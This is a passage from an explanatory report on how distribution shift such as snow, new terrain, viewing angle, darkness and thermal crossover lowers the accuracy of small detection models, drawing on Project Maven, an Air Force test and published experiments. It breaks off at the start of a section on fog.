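# How Battlefield Conditions Degrade Small Vision, Speech and Language Models

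## How the battlefield differs from a model's training data

Small machine-learning models now run on drones, armoured vehicles and field radios, where they detect vehicles in video, transcribe speech, and sort or translate messages. Engineers train these models on many examples, which they usually have to choose before anyone knows where the model will be used. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it is common in war. Smoke and snow change how a tank looks, enemies hide their equipment or use decoys, radios remove part of a speaker's voice, and soldiers invent words. These changes reduce a model's accuracy in different ways, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

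### Learning from examples

A detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and names what each box contains. It learns from photographs on which people have already drawn the boxes. The model is a long chain of simple arithmetic governed by numbers called parameters, which start out more or less random. For each photograph, the training program compares the model's boxes with the human ones, computes a penalty for the difference and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the penalty. After enough adjustments, the model's boxes mostly match the human ones. A speech recognizer learns the same way from recordings paired with transcripts. A language model at first needs no human labels, because it learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a huge body of text, and the text already contains the answer. Developers often fine-tune a model,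 which means they continue its training on a narrower set of examples from a particular task or place.

Training selects parameters that give low penalties on the example images, without any definition of a tank. To check that the model works on other images, developers usually shuffle their collection and hold part of it back as a test set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that shuffling makes the test data resemble the training data, since both parts share the same cameras, seasons and vehicles. Statistical theory guarantees that accuracy on one part carries over to the other, given enough examples and assuming that all the data come from one fixed distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) attributes this assumption to most research in the field. A detector's 95 percent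 test accuracy therefore applies only to new images from the same source as its training data.

Randomly shuffling images into training and test sets can overstate how well a model handles even new data of the same kind. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) does not shuffle its radar images, because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates and shuffling would put near-copies in both sets. Consecutive frames of drone video pose the same problem.

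Data that resemble a model's training data are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution. Only a test on out-of-distribution data gives much idea of how the model will perform somewhere new.

### Four kinds of shift

Here, x is an input, such as an image, and y is the right answer. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) is the share of each class, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer given x. The table follows the scheme in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), with novel classes added.

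| Kind of shift | P(x) | P(y) | P(y given x) | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | stays the same | snow on a known tank |
| Prior shift | changes as a result | changes | changes as a result | decoys become common |
| Concept shift | may stay the same | may change | changes | an ordinary word becomes a code word |
| Novel class | changes | zero in training, above zero in use | changes for the new class | a vehicle type absent from training |

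Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers don't. A T-72 under snow is still a T-72. A model can still fail because it has only an approximation of P(y|x), fitted where training examples were plentiful. González and colleagues point out that this approximation can be badly off in regions that were sparse in training and later become common. Shaya measured a fairly clean case with radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types, using the same vehicles throughout. Networks trained on images from a single depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) scored 83 to 89 percent at that angle. They averaged 58 percent when the angle differed by 15 degrees, 39 percent when it differed by 30 degrees and 26 percent when it differed by 45 degrees.

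Prior shift changes how common each class is but not how each class looks. Suppose that one launcher in ten in the training images is a decoy, and that an oddly flat surface shows on 60 percent of decoys and 20 percent of real launchers. Of every 100 launchers, 6 are then flat-looking decoys and 18 are flat-looking real ones, so a flat-looking launcher is a decoy only a quarter of the time, and the best answer is "real". If the enemy then builds decoys until they make up half of all launchers, a flat-looking launcher is a decoy three times in four, and the model's old answer is usually wrong. González and colleagues are careful to explain that P(y|x) therefore changes under prior shift as well, even though each class looks the same as before.

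Concept shift is a change in what an input means. If a unit starts saying "potatoes" for mortar shells, a language model that classifies the message as being about food supplies is applying a rule that used to be correct. The word may appear in radio traffic as often as before, so counting words would not detect the change.

The model has no correct answer available for a novel class. An ordinary classifier divides its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it gives an unknown vehicle the name of a known one. Something similar happened in another of Shaya's experiments, where 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and 10 had them only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network labeled 89.5 percent of the pictures of those 10 types as one of the 30.

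Other papers use these terms differently. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls the arrival of new classes "semantic shift", while the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) classifies it as concept shift. Real operations also combine different kinds of shift. For example, a winter offensive can bring snow, new vehicles and new code words in the same week.

### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David and colleagues asked how badly a model can do when it learns in one domain, the source, and works in another, the target. Their result covers yes-or-no classification, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle":

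target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The bound includes a further allowance for chance when the two domains are estimated from finite samples. Source error is the share of wrong answers on data like the training data. The divergence is based on how often two models with the same design but different parameters disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair (the ½ in the bound cancels the doubling). The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the best joint model, which is the single model of that design with the lowest sum.

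The bound follows from three inequalities. The trained model's error rate on the target is at most the best joint model's error rate there plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

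With invented values of 4 percent for the source error, 30 percent for half the divergence and 6 percent for λ, the target error is at most 40 percent. The actual error could be that high or only 4 percent, because the divergence comes from the worst pair of models and may count in full a difference that the actual model ignores, such as a changed date stamp in the corner of the video. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews and then applied them to reviews of clothing. For classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, which is a higher error rate than a coin toss would give. They state that the computed values are not numerical substitutes for the true error, but the error did rise as the source became more distant.

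The bound can serve as a practical warning because the divergence can be approximated without labels. An engineer trains a second classifier to tell source images from target images, and the more easily it succeeds, the further apart the domains are. Last week's drone footage could supply the target images. λ is harder to estimate because it requires labelled target data, and a team with plenty of that could train on it directly. Concept shift can affect λ alone. If a code word changes what a message means but leaves the mix of radio messages unchanged, the divergence is zero, and all the damage is in λ, which can't be detected without someone who knows the code.

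### Shortcuts

How much a given difference from the training data degrades a model depends on which features the model uses. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. They trained a small network to separate stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. It scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. Larger systems also learn shortcuts. Image networks trained on cows in grass have failed to recognize cows on a beach. One pneumonia detector did surprisingly poorly on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how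 common pneumonia was there.

The best-known military example is probably false. In the usual telling, an army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognize the weather or the time of day instead, because all the tank pictures came from one session. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected decades of contradictory versions, found no original source, and concluded that the incident probably never happened.

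Shaya's radar experiments are a better example. MSTAR is a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, which US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. A modern image network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1 percent of test images. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still picked the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. A network that saw the vehicle with most of the ground blanked out scored 98.5 percent, so the vehicle was enough for the task, though a network could usually identify it from the ground alone.

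Shaya also tested the effect of changing the scene, using a newer set of civilian vehicle images. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from those places but 22.8 percent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. A network given only the background fell from 75.6 to 6.9 percent. Hiding the background in training and testing raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 percent, which suggests the background had been misleading the network, but this recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points. Some ground remained visible around each vehicle and may account for part of the rest, but these results don't justify attributing the whole drop to the background. Training on more radar images did not help either. A network pretrained on about 180,000 of them relied more heavily on the MSTAR background, scoring 79.2 percent with the vehicle removed.

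Texture is the other shortcut that writers often mention, but newer evidence suggests that standard image networks depend on it less than earlier work claimed. Geirhos and colleagues described these networks as relying strongly on surface texture and largely ignoring overall shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested this by suppressing one cue at a time. A standard network, ResNet-50, kept 80 percent of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28 percent when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. The same network with a more modern training recipe kept 62 percent. Networks trained on overhead imagery depended more on texture, but their classes include things like fields and housing, so it's unclear how far the finding extends to vehicles seen from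 a drone.

### Edge models and how engineers shrink them

An edge model is small enough to run on the device that uses it, without a link to a data centre, so a drone can keep using it when the link is jammed. How large the model can be depends on the device's memory and battery and the time available for each answer. Object detectors are the smallest, with versions of the widely used YOLOv8 family ranging from about 3 million to 68 million parameters. OpenAI's Whisper speech recognizers range from 39 million to about 1.5 billion, and the smaller ones suit portable hardware. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) gives a typical range of 1.5 to 7 billion for language models on single-board computers. The largest open language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

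Engineers have three common ways to shrink a model to fit a device. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a parameter can take only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.237 becomes 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Pruning removes parts of a trained model. The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) notes that removing whole neurons, channels or layers suits standard hardware best. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Those outputs can contain more information than a label. For example, a teacher that gives 70 percent to "tank" and 25 percent to "self-propelled gun" also shows the student that the two look alike.

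Each method can reduce accuracy. According to *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), developers commonly follow pruning with distillation or fine-tuning to recover some of the lost accuracy. The language tests in that work are ordinary question-answering benchmarks, so they don't show whether small models degrade more than large ones when the data shift.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. Imagine test images with four tanks in them. The detector returns five boxes labelled "tank", and, in order of its confidence, they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. At each correct box, take the share of boxes so far that were correct: 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The fourth tank, which the detector missed, counts as zero. The average over the four tanks is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69 on the 100-point scale. If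 the same calculation for trucks gives 50, the mean over both classes is an mAP of about 59. (Scoring software uses a slightly more elaborate average.)

A predicted box counts as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as is common. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width to one side has an overlap of 0.67, so it passes the looser thresholds and fails the stricter ones. mAP can therefore fall even if the detector still finds every vehicle.

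Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "two tanks moving north past the old mill" and the transcript reads "two thanks moving past the old mill now", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra. That makes three errors over eight words, or 37.5 percent. A lower WER is better, and enough added words can push it above 100 percent. WER weights every word equally, so losing "north" counts the same as losing "the".

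A loss of accuracy can be absolute, in points, or relative, as a share of the starting score. On camouflaged vehicles, the detector that Stein and colleagues tested fell from 86.6 to 56.8 mAP, a loss of 29.8 points or 34 percent. The two measures can rank models differently. If a large model drops from 80 to 60 and a small one from 50 to 35, the large model has lost more points (20 against 15) but a smaller share of its starting score (25 percent against 30). Speech figures are even easier to misread. A recognizer whose WER rises from 5 to 10 percent has worsened by 5 points and doubled its errors, but it still gets roughly nine words in ten right.

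## Project Maven in snow and a US Air Force test from a new angle

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in April 2017 with a small team and the narrow task of using software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Officials and reporters have since given accuracy figures for it in desert, jungle and snow. In 2021 an Air Force general described a separate test, in which a target-recognition program trained on one view of a missile did badly on another. These figures are much rougher than Shaya's radar measurements, but they come from military systems and, in Maven's case, partly from real operations.

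Neither system was necessarily a small edge model. Maven's first algorithms ran on the computers that received the video, and the later Maven Smart System, a map-based targeting platform, relies on cloud servers. In published remarks, the general didn't give the size of the Air Force program or the hardware it ran on. The two cases show that a model can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when it doesn't have to fit on a drone, but they don't show whether small models lose more accuracy than large ones.

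### Eight days of updates in 2017

In December 2017 the Maven team tested its algorithms on video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the algorithms identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time a few days into the trials, and about 80 percent after just over a week. The team refined the software six times over about eight days, while analysts corrected its mistakes.

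The thousands of hours of training video also came from the Middle East. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said the new location was still "just different enough" to matter, with differences such as more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. That month, Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. The team hoped to have a million by the end of January, because the images had to cover many altitudes, resolutions, viewing angles and object densities.

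The improvement suggests that local footage recovered some accuracy, but the two figures came from different days, and the later footage may have been easier. Shanahan also gave no score for video like the training video, so we can't tell how far accuracy had already fallen when it was 60 percent.

Later reporting is less flattering. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, published a history of the project in 2026 after interviewing many of the people who built and used it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them. The operators later found some uses for them, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of the detections were wrong. Another review, *Point, click, destroy*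 (2026), mentions that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off and distracted the operators.

The Somali account and the official figures may describe different deployments. They could also both be true of the same one, because "correct" can mean several things for a detector. Suppose a video shows 100 real objects. The software finds 80 of them, names 64 of those correctly, and also draws 70 boxes around rocks, trees and clouds. It has correctly named 80 percent of the objects it found (64 of 80) and 64 percent of all the objects present. But only 43 percent of its boxes are right (64 of 150), so an operator would see more wrong boxes than right ones. The 2017 report does not explain which of these rates its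 percentages measured.

### Tanks in snow

The best-known Maven figures come from Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article, written after the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had shown her the Maven Smart System. As relayed in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow. If the two Maven figures are comparable, snow lowered its accuracy by 30 points, or half.

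The 84 and 60 percent scores may not be comparable. A second summary of the Bloomberg article, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same figures but for "objects" rather than tanks. Neither summary describes the test images or specifies how many there were or whether the soldiers and the software saw the same ones. York mentions only "various types of imaging data", and Maven takes in ordinary photographs, radar and infrared. Snow affects each differently. It is also unclear whether a false alarm on an empty field lowered the score.

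The most important missing number is the soldiers' own score in snow. If they stayed near 84 percent, the images still contained enough information to identify the tanks, and Maven's loss came mainly from its training data. That would fit with the data's emphasis on deserts, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary. If the soldiers also fell to 50 percent, the snow was obscuring the tanks for people too, and more training images would recover only part of the loss.

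Even in good conditions, the comparison between Maven's algorithms and people is less reliable than it looks. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Team members also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search far more territory than any person, and people can then check what it finds.

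### From desert to jungle to Ukraine

Manson's book provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure, 30 percent or lower. She added that the objects were different too, so the change in background can't account for the whole drop. Still, a drop of that size is consistent with Shaya's finding that networks can learn the ground along with the vehicle.

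Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed even more conditions at once. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms could not recognize tanks or objects in snow, and could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets. Snow on a familiar vehicle is covariate shift. Tanks may have been closer to a novel class, since Maven had been developed during counter-terrorism operations against enemies with few tanks. Turretless tanks pose a different problem, because a detector with a single "tank" class can label a wreck correctly and still leave an analyst unable to tell whether the tank needs another strike. Because these changes came together, the low scores can't be attributed to snow alone. It's also unclear whether the 30 percent figure published in 2024 comes from the same weeks.

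In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes officers who called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division to demand better algorithms. The companies retrained the algorithms overnight on new satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. Scores started to rise again, though she told The Wire China that this took time, and she gave no figure for how far they recovered. *Point, click, destroy* reports that one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that the military cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

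By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest", its euphemism for possible targets. Kraus gives totals of 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These totals are evidence that Maven was useful, but they are little evidence of its accuracy, because people reviewed what it found. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a square 20 kilometres on a side would contain 4,000 of them. A score that counted only the share of real tanks found would not reflect these errors.

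Weather continued to cause problems after the first retraining push. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with the Corps and its contractors, reports that soldiers noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed. The algorithms still worked, and the soldiers got developers to improve them for a wider range of conditions. Probasco gives no percentages, but the episode shows that a quick repair needs users who notice the decline, new images, people to label them and developers on call. A model on a drone would need all of these too, and someone would have to load the new version between flights. If jamming cuts the link mid-mission, the drone has to finish with the model it took off with.

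The reviews of Manson's book and these interviews describe performance in 2025 and 2026 but give no comparable percentages, though the military presumably has its own. The clearest recent account concerns ships. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking. Recognition was not the only problem when the military tried to move Maven's algorithms onto drones. It also faced late deliveries and manufacturers who preferred their own software.

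### A missile from above

The Air Force test is known only from a short description by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. Defense One quoted him in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included in its December news roundup. The Air Force first gave the experimental program data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost straight overhead. Simpson said the program was then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

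A change of angle alters nearly everything a detector could use. A missile on its launcher has a height, a profile and visible wheels from the side, but from overhead it is a long thin rectangle, perhaps with a shadow. Shaya's radar networks did far worse at unfamiliar angles, so the angle is a plausible main cause here, but the Air Force also changed the sensor and the number of missiles. A program trained only on images of single missiles might have trouble with a group even from a familiar angle. Nobody has published a test that changes the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles one at a time.

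The program reportedly performed well in the original conditions, but Simpson gave no score for them, so the size of the drop to 25 percent is unknown. He also didn't explain how the Air Force counted a correct answer.

He was more worried about the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said. He probably meant that the program's confidence scores implied about 90 correct answers in 100, when it got about 25. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, and if so, this one was off by about 65 points.

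Neural classifiers can easily make this mistake. A typical one computes a raw score for each class, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total to get a probability. With a score of 3.2 for "missile" and 1.0 for "no missile", the results are about 24.5 and 2.7, so "missile" gets 24.5 / 27.2, or 90 percent. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. The calculation doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training images, and an unfamiliar shape can produce a wide gap by accident. Simpson didn't describe the program's design, so this may not be exactly what went wrong.

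Overconfidence matters because a model's confidence is an obvious way to decide which answers a person should check. If analysts review only the answers with confidence below 80 percent, they will catch most of a well-calibrated model's mistakes. With a model like the one in the Air Force test, they would catch few, and most of the answers that skipped review would be wrong.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The obvious remedy is more images from more angles, but Defense One points out that Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are. Developers have increasingly used artificial images to supply the missing views.

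### Tools that detect a shift

If a model's confidence can't be trusted on new data, a separate program could check incoming images and send an alert when they stop resembling the training set. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, tested three free software packages for this job, Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD, on overhead photographs in November 2026.

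The researchers trained three image classifiers to name the type of scene in images from RESISC45, a public collection. They then tested the classifiers on two other collections, AID and UC Merced, using only classes that the collections shared. The test images therefore showed familiar types of scene, but from new places and cameras. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out RESISC45 images and then on the new collection.

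| Model | RESISC45 to AID | Points lost | RESISC45 to UC Merced | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5 to 88.2 | 9.3 | 98.2 to 84.4 | 13.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7 to 91.0 | 6.7 | 98.4 to 88.2 | 10.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9 to 93.3 | 4.6 | 98.8 to 91.5 | 7.4 |

ResNet-18, the smallest of the three models, lost the most accuracy, but ViT-B/16 differs from the other two in design as well as size, so size may not explain all of the difference. The losses were much smaller than Maven's, but ResNet-18 made nearly nine times as many errors on UC Merced as on familiar images.

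Alibi-Detect and NannyML look for a shift across a window of images, here 16, 32 or 64 at a time. They work on features, the numbers that the classifier computes just before it chooses a class. One of their methods, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of training images below each value of a feature with the share of window images below it, and finds the largest gap. Suppose half of the training images have a value below 1.0 for some feature, but 14 of the 16 images in the window (87.5%) do. The gap at 1.0 is 37.5 percentage points. For one feature and 16 independent images, chance alone produces a gap above about 33 points only one time in twenty, so the test would report a shift. With 64 images the limit drops to about 17 points, so larger windows can reveal smaller shifts.

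In the experiments, detection generally improved with window size. On ResNet-18's features and the UC Merced images, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps across the whole range instead of taking the largest, had consistently high detection rates even with windows of 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger method detected few of the shifts in small windows and more in larger ones. The ranking was not stable, and the same method could behave differently with another classifier or image collection. The detection rate also counts only windows that had shifted, so it doesn't measure how often a method would raise a false alarm when the images had not shifted.

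PyTorch-OOD's methods judge each image separately, and they were much less reliable. Almansour and Tonguz scored them by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random shifted image as stranger than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With ResNet-18 and UC Merced, the six methods scored between 0.71 and 0.77. When the alarm threshold was set to classify 95 percent of one kind of image correctly, 83 to 88 percent of the other kind were misclassified. One of the six methods treats low confidence in the classifier's top answer as a sign of trouble. It scored 0.72, so confidence carried some information about the shift, but far too little to serve as an alarm by itself.

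Five of the six single-image methods took between 0.15 and 1 millisecond per image. The sixth, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. It had the best AUROC and took 3.7 milliseconds. The window methods generally needed more computing time, though the amount depended heavily on the software. Alibi-Detect ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test faster than NannyML did, and two Alibi-Detect methods that used a graphics processor were quicker than the methods that ran on an ordinary processor. All of these times come from a data-centre graphics card with 14 gigabytes of memory and its host computer, so a drone's processor would probably be slower.

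The times also leave out the wait for a window to fill. At one image per second, a 16-image window takes 16 seconds to fill and a 64-image window takes over a minute. Video at 30 frames per second would fill the smaller window in about half a second, but the frames would be nearly identical, and the statistical tests assume independent images. A drone hovering over a single lake could therefore set off an alarm even if the training set contained many lakes.

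## Night, fog, smoke and damaged video

Project Maven's algorithms encountered snow, new terrain and unfamiliar vehicles at the same time, but laboratory experiments can change one condition at a time. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, changed only the mix of day and night images in the training set. Xu used YOLOv5s, a small detector with about 7 million parameters, and photographs from BDD100K, a public collection of road scenes filmed from cars. Xu trained one version of the detector on each of five sets of 40,000 images and tested every version only on night images. The scores are mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.50, over ten classes such as cars, people and traffic lights.

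| Day images | Night images | Night mAP | Night mAP with artificial night images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

The first 5,000 night images raised the score by 10.1 points, and the next 15,000 added only 3.6. A team that has to label new footage by hand therefore gains the most from the first few thousand images. Xu gives no daytime scores, so we can't tell how far the best version fell short of its daytime performance.

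The last column shows the effect of CycleGAN, a program trained to restyle day photographs as night ones. The training needed 4,386 real night photographs, but nobody had to draw boxes around the cars in them. Restyling leaves every car where it was, so the boxes from the day photograph still fit. The artificial images raised the day-only detector's score by 6.1 points, a little under half the gain from making real night images half of the training set. Some of the artificial images had visible faults, such as green noise in the sky. Using artificial images added almost nothing once real night images were plentiful.

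Xu also tried to measure the shift between day and night images. Xu first used principal component analysis to reduce each image to a short list of numbers that captures the main ways in which the images vary, then compared the two sets using maximum mean discrepancy. This test adds the average similarity between two day images to the average similarity between two night images, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a day image and a night image. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same source. The p-value is the chance of a result at least that large when there is no real difference. Xu compared 1,000 images from each set, repeated the test 30 times, and got an average p-value of 0.03 for day training images against night images. With the artificial night images added, the average rose to 0.15.

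Xu takes the rise as a sign that the training set had moved closer to night conditions, but the higher detection scores are better evidence of that. A p-value of 0.15 means only that the test did not detect a difference. A value of 0.03 is surprisingly weak evidence for a difference as obvious as the one between day and night, so the short lists may have left out much of what changed.

### What darkness does to an image

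Night photographs have black skies, glare and pools of lamplight that are unfamiliar to a detector trained on daytime images. They also contain less information. Training on night images can fix the unfamiliarity, and it added at least 13.7 points in Xu's experiment, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

Cameras lose information in low light because fewer photons reach each pixel, and the number that arrive varies at random by about its own square root. A pixel that collects an average of 10,000 photons in daylight varies by about 100, or 1 percent. At dusk it might collect 100 and vary by about 10, or 10 percent. If a tank is 5 percent darker than the field behind it, the difference is five times the noise by day and half the noise at dusk. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but amplifies the noise by the same factor. A nearby tank may still stand out because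 the noise averages out over the thousands of pixels it covers, but a distant tank covers too few pixels for this to help enough. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera needs no outside light because it records the infrared radiation that objects emit. Brightness in its images depends mainly on temperature, so painted markings fade while hot engines and exhausts look bright. These images are unlike the data seen by a model trained on colour photographs. *WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) measured how this difference affects pedestrian detection in surveillance images. Its main detector was Faster R-CNN, which is older and heavier than the small YOLO models. The detector scored 71.2 on thermal images after training only on colour photographs, and 93.7 after fine-tuning on thermal images.

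Thermal cameras also differ from one another. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested YOLO models that detect small drones. Software inside the camera converts a finely graded measurement into 256 shades of grey, often readjusting the scale for every frame. In one sequence, the contrast changed abruptly and the detector lost a drone that was still visible in the following frames. Detectors of ground vehicles would face much the same camera problems.

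Two of the cameras had filmed the same flights, so the researchers could train a detector on one camera's images and test it on the other's. They report mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.25, a loose standard that suits tiny targets. On images from a FLIR camera, a detector trained on images from an InfraTec camera scored 61.4, almost as high as the 62.5 of a detector trained on FLIR images. The gap was much larger on InfraTec images, where the FLIR-trained detector scored 45.9 and the InfraTec-trained detector scored 69.0. A third collection displays heat in false colours. A detector trained on CST Anti-UAV, a large grey-scale collection, scored 1.0 on these images, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the false-colour images. The viewing positions differed too, so colour may not explain the whole gap.

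A thermal camera can also lose its target when the target and its background reach the same temperature, which is called thermal crossover. Suppose the hull of a parked tank with a cold engine is at 40°C in mid-afternoon and the grass behind it is at 30°C, and that before dawn the hull has cooled to 5°C and the grass to 10°C. The two temperatures must have been equal at some point in the evening, and they will be equal again in the morning as the sun warms the hull past the grass. Contrast therefore tends to vanish around dawn and dusk, though the exact times depend on the materials and the weather. Long spells of cloud or rain can keep contrast low for much of the day. A running engine usually leaves at least one hot spot.

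The CST Anti-UAV dataset has labels marking drones whose temperature matched that of their surroundings, a condition called thermal crossover. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven detectors on the dataset and scored them with and without crossover.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | mAP without crossover | mAP with crossover | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 3.2 | 86.4 | 54.2 | 32.2 | 37% |
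| YOLOv8s | 11.2 | 82.0 | 55.5 | 26.5 | 32% |
| YOLOv8m | 25.9 | 89.0 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 31% |
| YOLOv8l | 43.7 | 88.7 | 66.6 | 22.1 | 25% |
| YOLO11s | 9.4 | 92.9 | 61.8 | 31.1 | 33% |
| YOLO11m | 20.1 | 92.9 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 35% |
| YOLO11l | 25.3 | 94.4 | 63.3 | 31.1 | 33% |

In the YOLOv8 family, the smallest detector lost the most and the largest lost the least, but size made almost no difference in the newer YOLO11 family. The choice of training images affected scores far more than size or family did. On the CST test images, YOLOv8l scored from 13.1 to 74.7 depending on which collection it was trained on, while all seven detectors trained on CST itself scored between 64.8 and 75.9.

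More than half of the drones in CST carry the crossover label, so the detectors presumably saw many such examples in training. Their losses are therefore probably due to missing information rather than unfamiliarity. Clutter may explain some of the losses, since many drones with that label flew in front of buildings. YOLOv8l missed 12 percent of drones over water, 22 percent against the sky and 64 percent in front of buildings, although building scenes supplied 43 percent of its training frames.

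Comparable figures for military vehicles are hard to find. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of target detection in thermal video, attributes the lack of large labelled military datasets to confidentiality. Some researchers make substitute images. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) turned ordinary photographs grey and then recoloured them to look thermal. A recoloured photograph doesn't show which parts of a tank are hot, so a good score on such images is weak evidence that a model will work with a real thermal camera.

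### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the target's light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight towards it. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, use the standard formula for both effects:

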